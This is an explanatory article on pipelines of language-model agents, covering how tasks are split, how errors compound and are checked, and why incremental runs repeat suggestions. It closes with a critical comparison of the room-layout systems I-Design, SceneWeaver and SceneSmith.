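# Divide-and-conquer pipelines of language-model agents: splitting the work, checking it, and why long runs repeat themselves

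## What a pipeline of language-model agents is

In a pipeline of language-model agents, several instances of a language model each do one narrow part of a large task, and the output of one becomes the input of another. Developers use such pipelines to write software, search literature, draft reports and prove theorems. A pipeline can handle work that would not fit into a single run of a model. Its two typical problems are that an early mistake can affect every later step and that a long run can keep producing the same thing.

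### Models, agents and handoffs

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its context is all the text it can draw on as it writes, including instructions, documents, earlier outputs, and the response so far. Both the context and a single output have a maximum size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes a September 2026 model with a context of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives almost the same figures, 1,050,000 and 128,000. Both models can therefore take in about eight times as much text as they can write in one output. According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows*, accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect called "context rot".

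An agent is an instance of a model that does a defined job with its own instructions and context, sometimes using tools such as a search engine or a way to run code. Two agents may run on the same model and differ only in the text they receive. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for systems in which code fixes the steps in advance. The broader definition given here covers both, and most pipelines mix them.

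Suppose a town council wants a four-page briefing on replacing its street lamps with LEDs. A research agent searches for documents, reads thirty of them and writes two pages of notes with a source for each point. A drafting agent turns the notes into a briefing. A review agent either passes the draft or sends it back with objections. The decomposition is the division into these jobs, together with the rule for what each agent receives and returns. The point where the notes go to the drafting agent is a handoff, and sending back objections creates a feedback loop.

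The draft depends heavily on the handoff because the drafting agent sees only the notes. If the notes give an energy saving of 60% where the document had 40%, nothing in the agent's context contradicts the wrong figure. If they leave out the town's maintenance contract, the agent has no information about it. If they lack detail, the agent may fill the gap with a plausible cost per lamp that no document contains. That invented cost is a hallucination, which is content that a model states as fact or proposes as valid without support in its sources or in the actual state of the task.

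### Why split a task, and when not to

The first reason usually given for splitting a task is that a narrow instruction is easier to follow than a broad one. In its guide, Anthropic advises handling each consideration in a complex task with a separate call to the model, saying that models generally do better that way. The advice is based on work with customers, and the guide gives no measurements, but older experiments, described below, support it.

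Splitting also keeps contexts short. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes an agent that reads a customer's full order history and passes on a summary, so that the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. In the street-lamp case, the drafting agent never has to hold thirty documents in its context. Some texts, such as books before million-token models arrived, were too long for any context, so a pipeline had to summarize the pieces and then summarize the summaries.

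Some parts can run at the same time. Five research agents with six documents each will finish sooner than one agent with thirty, as long as no agent needs what another has found. When agents must build on each other's work, Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends against running them in parallel.

The last reason, and perhaps the most durable, is that a person or program can inspect the intermediate result at every handoff. A pipeline that writes an outline first can test it before writing the full text, and a person who dislikes the final briefing can check whether the fault began in the notes.

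Pipelines also have drawbacks. Each step in a sequence has to wait for the one before, and the extra tokens cost money. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes 2025 figures from Anthropic showing that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Anthropic therefore tells developers to try the whole task with a single agent first and to split it only if that agent can't do it reliably. By that rule, the street-lamp briefing may not need a pipeline, because a 2026 model could hold all thirty documents at once and write four pages from them. The main reason to split this task is to get a second look at the draft, which a single agent would not provide.

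### Where the idea came from

The idea predates capable language models. Ought, a research organization, presented it in May 2018 as factored cognition, initially with people as the workers. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with the power to delegate up to 100 sub-tasks to fast copies of oneself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and 100 copies of its own, and so on. The aim is to find out which problems such a tree of workers could solve. This is hard because the workers "don't know the big picture", so each contribution has to make sense almost without context. Ought's report of January 2020 covers an experiment of this kind, in which participants evaluated arguments about movie reviews one step at a time.

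Part of Ought's motive was oversight. The tutorial version of its *Factored Cognition*, from September 2022, is about language models and argues that people can supervise reasoning more easily when it consists of explicit steps than when they can judge only the final result.

By then others had tried the approach on real models. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) defined chaining as breaking a task into steps, each an independent run of a model, with the output of one or more steps used as input to the next. In one example, the input is blunt feedback that identifies three faults in a colleague's presentation. A single prompt asking for a friendlier version with suggestions produced a bland paragraph that missed some of the faults. The chain first listed the faults, then generated suggestions for each one in a separate call, then combined the results into a paragraph.

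Twenty employees of a software company used both a chain and an ordinary prompt box, with the same model behind each, to write such a review or to make English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Two raters, who did not know which interface produced which result, preferred the chained one 85% and 80% of the time. The difference is clear, but the study did not test an unattended pipeline. The researchers had designed the default chains for these tasks, and participants edited the intermediate results as they went, so the gain came from the chain and a person's oversight together. The oversight helped directly when participants treated single steps as "unit tests" (a programmer's term for testing one component alone) and removed bad items before they reached the next step. However, four of the twenty had trouble seeing how a change to one entry would affect the final result.

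Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their method, the model first breaks a problem into a list of easier sub-problems, then solves them in order, with each new prompt containing the earlier questions and answers. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, where worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning in a single output. One of their tests was SCAN, in which the model turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. Both methods had the same worked examples for translating commands, but only least-to-most prompting had a stage for breaking up long commands. When the test required longer action sequences than the standard training set contains, least-to-most prompting got 99.7% right and chain-of-thought got 16.2%, a difference due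 to the decomposition. However, SCAN is a tiny artificial language, the researchers had chosen examples to cover all of its meanings, and few real tasks can be split up so easily.

In 2023, researchers began to give the steps roles and have them exchange messages. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presented a software framework in which each agent keeps its own context and replies automatically to every message it receives, until some condition ends the conversation. The basic pair is an assistant, which writes code to solve a problem, and a "user proxy", which runs the code and sends back the result or the error message. On 120 difficult competition problems in mathematics, this pair did better than GPT-4 alone. The comparison is weak evidence about conversation between models, because the user proxy can be a program that runs code without using a model. Other systems of the period,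 such as ChatDev, used a model for every role, including product manager and programmer.

Zhou and colleagues wrote their prompts in a compressed notation because models of the time usually accepted no more than 2,048 tokens, about a five-hundredth of the limit in 2026. Several tasks that needed a chain in 2021 now need only a one-sentence prompt, although the arithmetic of long chains has not changed.

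### How errors compound

Take a pipeline of n stages. Suppose each stage succeeds with probability p, the stages fail independently of each other, and nothing repairs a failure. Then the probability that all of them succeed is

$$P = p^n.$$

A long pipeline can be unreliable even when each stage is fairly reliable. If each stage succeeds with probability p = 0.95, four stages all succeed with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, and twenty stages with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

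Now put a check after every stage, and let it catch and correctly repair 80% of the errors. The success rate per stage rises to

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.99,$$

and twenty stages succeed with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. An imperfect check has more than doubled the chance of a clean run. (Voting, where several agents attempt the same step and the most common answer wins, is another way to raise p.)

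These calculations assume that errors are independent, that every repair is correct, and that the check raises no false alarms. The last assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose the check also spoils a fraction f of the correct outputs by demanding a change that makes them wrong. The success rate per stage becomes 0.95(1 − f) + 0.04. With f at 2%, that is 0.971, and the twenty-stage figure drops from 82% to about 56%. Once f passes roughly 4%, the pipeline would do better with no check at all, because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that spoiling a small fraction of them outweighs repairing most of the wrong ones.

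When errors are not independent, the formula can predict too few or too many error-free runs. If one confusing document causes most of the errors, they cluster in a few runs, and more runs finish without errors than the formula predicts. If long contexts make later stages worse, p falls as the run goes on, and the formula overestimates how many runs finish without errors.

One experiment by Zhou and colleagues allows a rough test of the pⁿ prediction. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". A list of four words needs three joins, and a list of twelve needs eleven. Most errors under least-to-most prompting occurred in the joining, where the model dropped or doubled a letter. The table compares the measured accuracy with pⁿ, where each join counts as a stage and p is calculated from the four-word lists.

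| Words in list | Least-to-most, measured | Predicted | Chain-of-thought, measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.0% | 94% | 84.2% | 84% |
| 6 | 88.4% | 90% | 69.2% | 75% |
| 8 | 83.0% | 87% | 50.2% | 67% |
| 10 | 76.4% | 83% | 39.8% | 60% |
| 12 | 74.0% | 80% | 31.8% | 53% |

The formula slightly overestimates accuracy for least-to-most prompting. It is badly wrong for chain-of-thought prompting, where accuracy falls much faster than a constant p allows, which suggests that each step became less reliable as the list grew. Errors still compounded when the problem was split, but splitting seems to have kept the error rate of each step roughly constant, which raised accuracy by 42 percentage points at twelve words.

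### A model's opinion and an external check

The 80% in the calculation above was an assumption, and a real check's success rate depends on what information the checker has. If the review agent in the street-lamp example receives only the draft, it can give only a model's opinion. It can notice that two paragraphs contradict each other or that a claim sounds unlikely, but it will probably miss a wrong figure in a smooth sentence. If the review agent and the drafting agent use the same model, they may also miss the same errors, which would violate the calculation's assumption of independence.

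An external check gets its feedback from a source other than a model's opinion, such as a test that runs the code, a validator that rejects a file in the wrong format, a proof checker, or the source document. For the briefing, a short program could look for each figure in the document the draft cites for it and reject the draft if any figure is missing. Anthropic calls such results from the environment "ground truth" and considers them crucial at each step of an agent's work. It recommends using a deterministic tool instead of an evaluating agent when such a tool exists.

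Some evidence supports this preference. Li, Leung and Shen (2024), in *Towards Goal-oriented Prompt Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of fifty studies, report that error messages from unit tests improved generated code more than a model's reflection on its own output did. They suggest this is because a failed test shows exactly which line and value are wrong. The finding concerns code, where tests are easy to write and run. Prose has fewer such tests, and even a good external check covers only what it tests. For example, the program that looks up figures would pass a sentence that gives 40% for one town when the source gives it for another. A review agent with the source document in its context falls between self-reflection and an external test. Its verdict is still a model's judgement, but a person can check it against the same page of the source.

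### How a run comes to repeat itself

Suppose the research agent begins by listing twenty questions about street lamps. In one-pass generation, it writes all twenty in one output. In incremental generation, the pipeline asks for one question, has it answered, and then asks for the next in view of the answers so far. One-pass generation takes less compute, and the agent can still write each question in view of the earlier ones, but the answers can't change the plan. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Large Language Model Agent*, see the same weakness in plans that an agent must follow without deviation, which are inflexible and let errors accumulate. Incremental generation can adapt to the answers and check each item as it arrives, but it needs many more calls, and each call may propose something the run already has.

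A pipeline can repeat a suggestion because its model calls have no memory of each other. If it sends the same prompt twenty times in fresh contexts, each answer is a new draw from the same distribution, and a suggestion with a 30% chance of coming up will appear about six times. More random sampling makes the answers more varied, but each call still runs without access to the others' answers. One remedy is to vary the prompts. For their study of chaining, Wu and colleagues built a flashcard chain that first listed situations a traveller might meet, then asked for sentences about each one separately.

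The other obvious remedy is to put the earlier questions into the prompt, but this fails in a different way, because the model does not use the list even though it is in the context. It proposes "What would upkeep cost?" when "How much would the town save on maintenance?" is forty lines above. Context rot is one likely cause. Another is that models tend to continue patterns already in the text. Wu and colleagues noted in 2021 that long outputs drift into redundant content and, in severe cases, repeat one phrase over and over. A program can reject an exact duplicate, but catching a paraphrase like the one about upkeep requires comparing meanings, which usually means relying on a model's opinion again.

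When several agents work at once, two of them can also do the same sub-task because neither has any information about the other. Two research agents may both spend an hour on the same government study of LED lighting. A list of earlier outputs would not have prevented this, since both began before either had written anything. They lack shared state, which is a record outside any one agent's context that shows which sub-tasks are done, which an agent has claimed and which are still open. Each agent has to enter its claim in that record before it starts.

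## I-Design: five agents furnish a room

*I-Design* (Çelen, Han and colleagues, 2024) splits the job of furnishing a room among five agents. The user enters a request, the room's dimensions and the number of objects it should contain. The agents, which all run on GPT-4 under the AutoGen framework, choose the furniture and decide where each piece goes in relation to the others. A program that doesn't use a language model then calculates the coordinates. When the developers tried having the agents add furniture bit by bit, some pieces came up repeatedly.

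### From a request to a floor plan

One of the test requests is for a bedroom of 4 by 5 metres with a comfortable bed, soft lighting, storage, and a reading nook with a chair and a bookshelf. Suppose the user asks for eight objects. (The furniture below is an illustration and does not come from a real run.)

The Interior Designer agent lists the objects and gives each a style, a material, a size in metres and a quantity. Here it lists a bed, a bedside table, a wardrobe, a bookshelf, an armchair, a lamp, an alarm clock and a stack of books. The Interior Architect then places every object relative to a wall or another object, and states whether the two are adjacent and which wall the object faces. Its prompt allows six prepositions between objects (on, left of, right of, in front, behind and under) and two between an object and a part of the room (on and in the corner).

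The two outputs together make a scene graph, a network whose nodes are the objects, walls, floor and ceiling. Each edge connects two nodes and records the preposition that relates them and whether they are adjacent. If a lamp stands on a bedside table, the table is the parent and the lamp its child. The Architect does not have to work out exact distances, such as the lamp being 1.35 metres from the west wall.

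The Engineer rewrites all this in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. Next, the Layout Corrector repairs relations that could not hold in a real room:

| Object | Architect's placement | After the Layout Corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | on the south wall | unchanged |
| Bedside table | left of the bed, adjacent to it | unchanged |
| Wardrobe | left of the bed, right of the bedside table | on the west wall |
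| Bookshelf | behind the bed | on the east wall |
| Armchair | in front of the bookshelf | unchanged |
| Lamp | on the bedside table | unchanged |
| Alarm clock | on the bedside table | unchanged |
| Stack of books | on the bedside table | removed |

The bed stands against the south wall, so a bookshelf behind it would be outside the room. The wardrobe would have to fit between the bed and the bedside table, but those two should touch. The bedside table is too small for a lamp, a clock and a stack of books, so the books are left out, and the user gets seven objects instead of eight.

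The graph still places both the lamp and the clock "on the bedside table" without specifying where they are relative to each other. The Layout Refiner adds the missing relation, for instance that the clock is to the right of the lamp. It also has to keep the graph free of cycles. If the lamp and the clock were each positioned relative to the other, neither could be placed first.

The placement program uses backtracking: it tries positions and undoes them when a later object can't be placed. First it calculates how much space each object needs for its children, so that it leaves a gap to the left of the bed for the bedside table. Then it works outwards from the room. The bed, the wardrobe and the bookshelf depend directly on walls and have depth 1. The bedside table and the armchair have depth 2, and the lamp and the clock have depth 3. For each object, the program computes the region that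 its relations allow and picks a random point in it. If the armchair doesn't fit anywhere because the bookshelf is too close to the bed, the program clears all positions at depth 2 and beyond, picks new ones for the objects at depth 1, and tries again.

Finally, the pipeline searches Objaverse, a large library of 3D models, for the best match to each object's name, style and material, and resizes that model to fit the space in the plan. Resizing can distort the model, for example when the agent's dimensions suit a closed laptop but the library supplies an open one.

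### What the checks can and cannot catch

The pipeline has two feedback loops, and both depend on external checks.

The Engineer's loop is the simpler one. A validator checks each JSON entry against a schema, a formal description of the fields an entry must have and the values they may take. If the entry does not conform, the validator returns an error message and the Engineer rewrites the entry. When the fault is a preposition outside the permitted list, the message includes the list. Exact feedback of this kind helped with generated code in the studies Li and colleagues surveyed.

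The schema loop catches formatting errors but not factual ones. An entry fails if it has no size, or if it puts the armchair "near" the bookshelf, because "near" is not in the vocabulary. But if the Architect puts the armchair in front of the bookshelf and the Engineer writes "behind", the entry passes even though it is wrong. A lamp on "desk_2" would also pass in a room with no desk, because the schema defines the format of an entry and doesn't record what is in the room.

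The Layout Corrector's loop deals with content, or at least with geometry. A program searches the graph for three kinds of conflict:

- An object lies outside the room, like the bookshelf behind the bed.
- An object stands between two others that should be adjacent, like the wardrobe.
- A parent is too small for its children. The example in the paper is a table with two chairs on its left side, which must be wide enough for both.

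The agent receives a description of a conflict and either proposes a different relation or removes the object. The program then rebuilds the graph and runs the same checks on the repaired version. When a parent is too small, the model picks the least essential object, and the program deletes it along with everything that depends on it. Deleting the bedside table, for example, would also delete the lamp and the clock.

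This division of labour is sensible because a program can find conflicts by calculation, while choosing a better place for a bookshelf takes some knowledge of bedrooms. An impossible relation is a kind of hallucination, and the program should catch any that break its three rules, however plausible they sound.

The rules can also raise false alarms. The program treats every object as a box, so a plant whose leaves spread wider than its stand counts as a child object too big for its parent, although many real plants stand that way. The user can therefore lose a plant that was fine.

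The rules don't cover many errors. If the Designer leaves out a bookshelf that the user asked for, no later check compares the list with the request. If it makes the bed 1.2 metres long, too short for an adult, the program accepts the figure and arranges the room around it. The room's description contains no doors or windows (the Designer's prompt even forbids curtains), so the program doesn't treat a wardrobe across the doorway as a conflict.

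The checks are also local, so a graph can pass when each relation is possible by itself but the room as a whole is too full. Çelen and colleagues report that the placement program sometimes finds no solution, typically when a small room has to hold many objects. This failure appears after the agents have finished, and the pipeline has no loop for returning to the Designer to ask for less furniture.

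The developers say feedback helped remove unwanted behaviour and hallucinations. They do not report how often the validator rejected an entry or how many conflicts the Corrector repaired, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Why the agents list everything at once

The Designer and the Architect each handle the whole room in one output. Çelen and colleagues explain why in the appendix: when they tried incremental generation, with the agents suggesting and placing objects as the room filled up, some objects came up repeatedly. They think the agents may struggle to make sense of a half-finished scene as the number of objects grows.

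Two other observations in the paper fit this explanation. As the scene graph grows, GPT-4 becomes more likely to propose unreasonable relations, because placing another object means considering its parent's rotation, the parent's other children and the free space together. The model also fails to track how much space is left, so furniture piles up in one part of the room. Both problems remain in the one-pass version. GPT-4 still interprets crowded rooms poorly, but the Designer can list the furniture before the room is crowded.

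The wording of the request is another possible cause. The Designer's published prompt calls for "essential new objects". If the incremental version used similar words at each step, every call was another request for whatever a bedroom needs most, and the likeliest answer may not change much once the room has a bed. Replacing the half-finished scene in the prompt with a plain list of the objects already chosen could help separate the two causes. If the repeats stopped, the scene was too hard to interpret, and if they continued, the wording would be the more likely cause. The paper reports no such experiment.

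Repetition is also hard to define for furniture, because a second bedside table is normal but a second double bed in a small room is not. In one-pass generation, the Designer fills in a quantity field, so "bedside table, 2" is clearly deliberate. In an incremental run, a second bedside table might complete a pair, or the model might have overlooked the first. A program that rejected every duplicate name would also reject all but one of the chairs for a dining table.

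The evidence for the repetition is thin. Çelen and colleagues do not say which objects came up again, how often, at what point in the run, or what the incremental prompts looked like. The pipeline's code generates the furniture list in one pass and does not count repeats. The claim rests on the developers' own observation, which is believable because they tried both methods and chose their design accordingly, but it gives no rate to compare with other systems. Later experiments with lists of ideas and a video game do measure repetition. The later systems SceneWeaver and SceneSmith build rooms step by step despite the repetition reported here.

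The Engineer, by contrast, works incrementally without trouble. It converts the Designer's and the Architect's entries for one object, then moves on to the next. Çelen and colleagues explain that this step is independent for each object. That is nearly true, but the Engineer also needs the identifiers of objects it has already converted, so that "left of the bed" refers to the correct bed. More important for repetition, the Engineer never has to choose an object. It goes through a completed list one item at a time, which gives an agent little opportunity to propose the same thing twice.

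The drawback is that the handoff between the Designer and the Architect can fail. The program pairs the Designer's entries with the Architect's, so the two lists must have the same length. If the Architect merges two objects into one entry, the run stops with an error. *Direct Numerical Layout Generation for 3D Indoor Scene Synthesis via Spatial Reasoning* (2025), which presents a competing system, attributes I-Design's limited robustness partly to failures in communication between agents. A mismatch between the lists would be one such failure.

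Another reason for dividing the work was that GPT-4 could write at most 4,000 tokens at a time. If a full entry took 150 tokens, that would be enough for about 26 objects, and the living rooms in the paper's tests had 23.6 on average. Çelen and colleagues also noticed that as an output approached the limit, GPT-4 followed its instructions far less closely and suggested objects or placements that the user had not wanted. The 2026 models described earlier can write 32 times as much, so a single agent could now write out the whole room. The checks would still be worth keeping, since they do not depend on the length of the output.

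### How much better than a single call?

Çelen and colleagues compared I-Design with *LayoutGPT* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system that furnishes a room in a single call to a model. *LayoutGPT* gave the model a few example rooms of similar size from the 3D-FRONT dataset, written in a format like the style sheets that position elements on a web page. The model then produced a new room in the same format, giving every size, position and orientation as a number, with no placement program to correct it. Some errors arose because the model occasionally copied values straight from an example room with different dimensions.

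For the comparison, both systems furnished ten bedrooms and ten living rooms from simple requests such as "Design me a bedroom". Both took their 3D models from Objaverse. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, rated pictures of the results. People looked at pairs of rooms and chose the more realistic one.

| Measure | LayoutGPT | I-Design |
|---|---|---|
| Objects per room | 6.2 | 18.2 |
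| Rooms with an object out of bounds | 57.6% | 0% |
| Average overlap between objects, by volume | 7.58 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4V rating, from 0 to 10 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| People's preference, bedrooms | 42% | 58% |
| People's preference, living rooms | 38% | 62% |

I-Design comes out ahead on every line, but the two most striking lines prove the least.

I-Design takes the number of objects as an input, and its Designer suggests as many as the prompt asks for, so the figure of 18.2 objects per room largely reflects what the experimenters requested. LayoutGPT has no such setting and follows its examples. Bedrooms in the dataset contain about five objects, and LayoutGPT's bedrooms had 5.5. The result shows that I-Design can fit eighteen objects into a room with little overlap, but it is no evidence that the agents choose furniture better.

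The out-of-bounds rate is zero because the placement program accepts only positions inside the room, and a run that finds no solution produces no finished room to score. The number of failed runs would be more informative, but the paper does not give it.

Çelen and colleagues almost certainly took the figures behind LayoutGPT's 57.6% from the original LayoutGPT paper, although their table describes ten rooms of each type for both methods. The 57.6% is the average of 51.06% for bedrooms and 64.15% for living rooms. Ten rooms cannot produce either number, because each room counts as valid or invalid and the rate must therefore be a multiple of 10%. Feng and colleagues reported the same two percentages in the original paper, where they tested LayoutGPT with GPT-4 on 423 bedrooms and 53 living rooms. The percentages correspond to 216 invalid bedrooms and 34 invalid living rooms.

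So the table compares 20 of I-Design's rooms with 476 other rooms of different dimensions. The measure's baseline on that dataset is also above zero. When Feng and colleagues scored layouts drawn at random from the examples, 11% of the bedrooms and 9% of the living rooms had furniture out of bounds. LayoutGPT's rates are still far higher, so it clearly had trouble with boundaries, but it is not known how much trouble it had in the 20 rooms that GPT-4V and the human voters looked at.

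The ratings are better evidence, since they compare rooms that both systems made for this test. GPT-4V rated each room three times on its function, layout, colours and atmosphere, and I-Design led LayoutGPT by 0.9 points out of 10. For I-Design's living rooms, the standard deviations were 2.6 points on function and 2.1 on layout, each more than twice its lead over LayoutGPT on that measure. I-Design's rooms also had three times as many objects, which may have made them look more finished.

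A second set of ratings, without LayoutGPT, shows a gap in how the pipeline divides the work. Requests that described what a room was for averaged 6.4, while requests about colour or atmosphere scored between 4.3 and 5.0 in every category. Çelen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to their pipeline ignoring the materials of the walls, floor and ceiling. No agent chooses these materials, so a user who wants a cosy room with warm colours gets suitable furniture but bare walls.

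In the user study, people cast 1,914 votes on 100 pairs of rooms. A preference of 58% or 62% is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. The result is less certain than the number of votes suggests, because all the votes concern the same twenty rooms per system, and a few unusually good or bad rooms could shift it. Participants also answered two control questions designed to make them assess collisions and level of detail. These are I-Design's strong points, so the questions may have biased the vote slightly in its favor.

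Even a large and certain lead over LayoutGPT would not show that five agents are better than one, because I-Design also describes positions by relations instead of coordinates, uses a placement program, and has about three times as many objects per room. A more direct test would have a single agent write the whole scene graph and pass it to the same checks and placement program. The paper includes neither this test nor one with any of the five agents removed. Çelen and colleagues say they observed better performance when each agent had an easier sub-problem, but, as with the repeated suggestions, they give no other evidence.

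*Holodeck* (2023), which describes another system, asked people to rank rooms that contained the same objects but were arranged by different methods. Holodeck's own method, which places objects according to constraints, did better than coordinates taken directly from a language model. The model's coordinates did no better than random placement without collisions. This suggests that much of I-Design's advantage could come from leaving the arithmetic to a program, which would work just as well with one agent.

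I-Design's largest apparent advantage in the original table almost disappeared in a later test. In *WorldEdge*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several systems the same lists of objects for 150 rooms. LayoutGPT put only 0.09% of objects out of bounds, and I-Design put none. The rate is per object, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 57.6% of rooms, but even with twenty objects in every room it would affect fewer than 2% of rooms. The two tests used different rooms and may have used different models, which could account for part of the change.

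I-Design returned layouts for 135 of the 150 rooms and placed 71.65% of all the objects, while LayoutGPT placed all of them. If the fifteen missing rooms had an average number of objects, I-Design placed about 80% of the objects in the rooms it finished. The Corrector's deletions are a likely cause of the missing objects. They also make the zero out-of-bounds rate less impressive, because a deleted object can't be out of bounds.

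Collisions were also more common, at 29% of objects for I-Design and 22% for LayoutGPT. Before scoring, Shan and colleagues put each unplaced object at the centre of the room, where it was likely to collide with something, so this comparison is harsher on I-Design than it should be. I-Design took 349 seconds per room, compared with 33 for LayoutGPT.

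## SceneWeaver and SceneSmith: building a room step by step

I-Design's agents work from text, and its developers gave up incremental generation because some pieces of furniture came up repeatedly. SceneWeaver (September 2025) and SceneSmith (February 2026) went back to building rooms in steps, but they give the agents a rendered picture of the half-finished room before they decide what to do next. Two other systems from 2026 take different approaches. SceneOrchestra plans all its steps at the start, and SceneMosaic begins with a complete layout and repairs it.

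### How SceneWeaver chooses its next step

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *SceneWeaver*, describe a planning agent with eleven tools. Three of them produce a complete starting layout, three add objects, and five make corrections, such as turning a chair round or removing an object. Once there is a starting layout, each step goes like this:

1. The planner receives the user's request, a record of the previous step, and the current room, both as a list of objects with coordinates and as a picture from above. In the picture, every object has a labelled box and an arrow that marks its front.
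2. It also receives marks from 0 to 10 for realism, functionality, layout and completeness, with comments, all from a model such as GPT-4.
3. The planner names the most serious problem, rates the tools that might solve it, and picks one. A tool that has just failed on the same problem gets a lower rating.
4. The tool proposes changes. A physics program puts the 3D models in place and shifts them to remove overlaps and bring stray objects back inside the room.
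5. The program renders the room again and the judging model marks it. If the marks drop sharply, the planner can undo the step.

The loop ends when the planner finds no serious problem, or after ten steps.

In one run, the starting scene got its lowest mark, a 4, for completeness. The planner used a tool to put objects on a shelf, and the mark rose to 6. Layout was now the weakest point because an earlier step had left a bathroom sink in an odd place, so the planner removed the sink. It then spread out some crowded dining tables and finally put things on them. Over five steps, the four marks went from 6, 6, 5 and 4 to 8, 7, 8 and 8.

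Yang and colleagues limit the planner's memory to one step to avoid hallucination, so the room itself has to serve as the record of what earlier steps added. Each call also has a specific job, such as filling an empty shelf, rather than an open request for one more piece of furniture. If SceneWeaver repeats itself less than I-Design's abandoned version did, the picture is only one possible reason.

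### Does the feedback help?

Yang and colleagues tested the system on short requests such as "Design me a kitchen". These are the averages for eight room types, with three rooms of each:

| Measure | LayoutGPT | Holodeck | I-Design | SceneWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects per room | 7.3 | 22.3 | 14.3 | 36.5 |
| Colliding pairs per room | 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Realism | 6.0 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
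| Functionality | 6.1 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Layout | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Completeness | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

The marks favour SceneWeaver because GPT-4 judged the finished rooms on the same four criteria that guide SceneWeaver's planner. The planner spends the whole run trying to raise its lowest mark, which the other systems had no chance to do. Twenty human participants still agreed with the ranking. They gave SceneWeaver the highest ratings on every criterion, and in direct comparisons they preferred its rooms to I-Design's 94% of the time.

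Yang and colleagues tested what the feedback contributes by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system. One version received no marks or comments, and another planned all its steps at the start.

| Version | Objects | Realism | Functionality | Layout | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 34.7 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| No marks or comments | 25.0 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
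| All steps planned at the start | 29.3 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

The full loop does best on every measure, but the test covered only three kitchens. The judge gives whole marks, so the layout gap between the full loop and the advance plan is just one mark on one kitchen. The functionality gap is five marks, which is harder to dismiss.

Most of the benefit also seems to need more than a few steps. When Yang and colleagues stopped the loop after three steps, SceneWeaver's bedrooms scored 8.6, 9.3, 7.5 and 7, compared with 8.6, 9.3, 7.6 and 6.1 for I-Design's, so SceneWeaver was ahead only on completeness. A full run averages about seven steps, 64 minutes and 50 cents in model fees.

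Yang and colleagues do not count repeated objects, but surplus ones clearly occur, because the instructions for the removal tool list "redundant and unnecessary objects" as its first use. In another kitchen test, the starting layouts alone averaged 23.0 objects. The average fell to 16.3 with the correction tools on, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the removal of redundant items. Neither version had the tools for adding objects, so the surplus came from the starting layout. Evidently, one-pass generation can overfill a room too, although "redundant" here may mean unnecessary rather than duplicated.

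### SceneSmith: furniture first, small objects last

*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates rooms for testing robots in simulation. A robot needs cups to pick up and cupboards to open, so the rooms have to contain many small, separate objects. SceneSmith first lays out the walls, doors and windows, then adds furniture, wall objects, ceiling lights and finally small objects. Each room gets its own agents, and in the last stage each table or shelf does too. The agents start every stage with an empty memory.

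Three agents, all running on GPT-5.2, share the work of a stage. The designer adds, moves and removes objects. The critic scores the result from 0 to 10 in several categories and explains the scores, but has no tools for changing the room. The orchestrator accepts the result, asks for a revision or restores a saved version. In one pharmacy, the designer's additions lowered the scores, so the orchestrator restored the previous version and asked for a different approach, with the failed attempt still in the designer's context.

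The designer can run any number of checks before handing over its work. In the furniture stage, it can request a view from above and four from the corners, with a coordinate grid and labels. It can also get exact positions and sizes as text, so it doesn't have to estimate them from an image. Other tools calculate whether objects overlap, whether a chair faces the table, whether a wardrobe blocks a door, and whether a robot of a given width can reach every part of the floor. After the furniture stage and again after the small objects, a physics program pushes overlapping objects apart, lets everything settle under gravity and removes whatever falls over.

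Dividing the work into stages should also limit repetition. If the furniture designer asks for a coffee mug, a routing step rejects the request because mugs belong to a later stage. Before the small objects go in, a model decides which pieces of furniture should hold something and lists suitable items for each. The agent that fills a desk therefore works from a short list and pictures of that desk rather than the whole room.

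However, later stages cannot always revise earlier ones. Pfaff and colleagues show a TV stand whose 3D model already included a television, which a later stage should have supplied. They also describe a shelf with too little room for the bottles.

### Results, and what happens without the critic

Pfaff and colleagues wrote or collected 210 requests, 179 of them for single rooms. Many were much more specific than SceneWeaver's, down to the number of chairs and where they should stand. They ran earlier systems on the same single-room requests:

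| Measure | I-Design | SceneWeaver | SceneSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects per room | 13.0 | 13.5 | 71.1 |
| Requested quantities met | 69.3% | 41.8% | 82.9% |
| Requested relations between objects met | 28.6% | 15.3% | 67.6% |
| Objects in collision | 3.0% | 12.5% | 1.2% |
| Objects that stay in place under gravity | 60.8% | 37.3% | 95.6% |

In a study with 205 participants, people found SceneSmith's rooms more realistic than I-Design's in 94% of comparisons and than SceneWeaver's in 92%.

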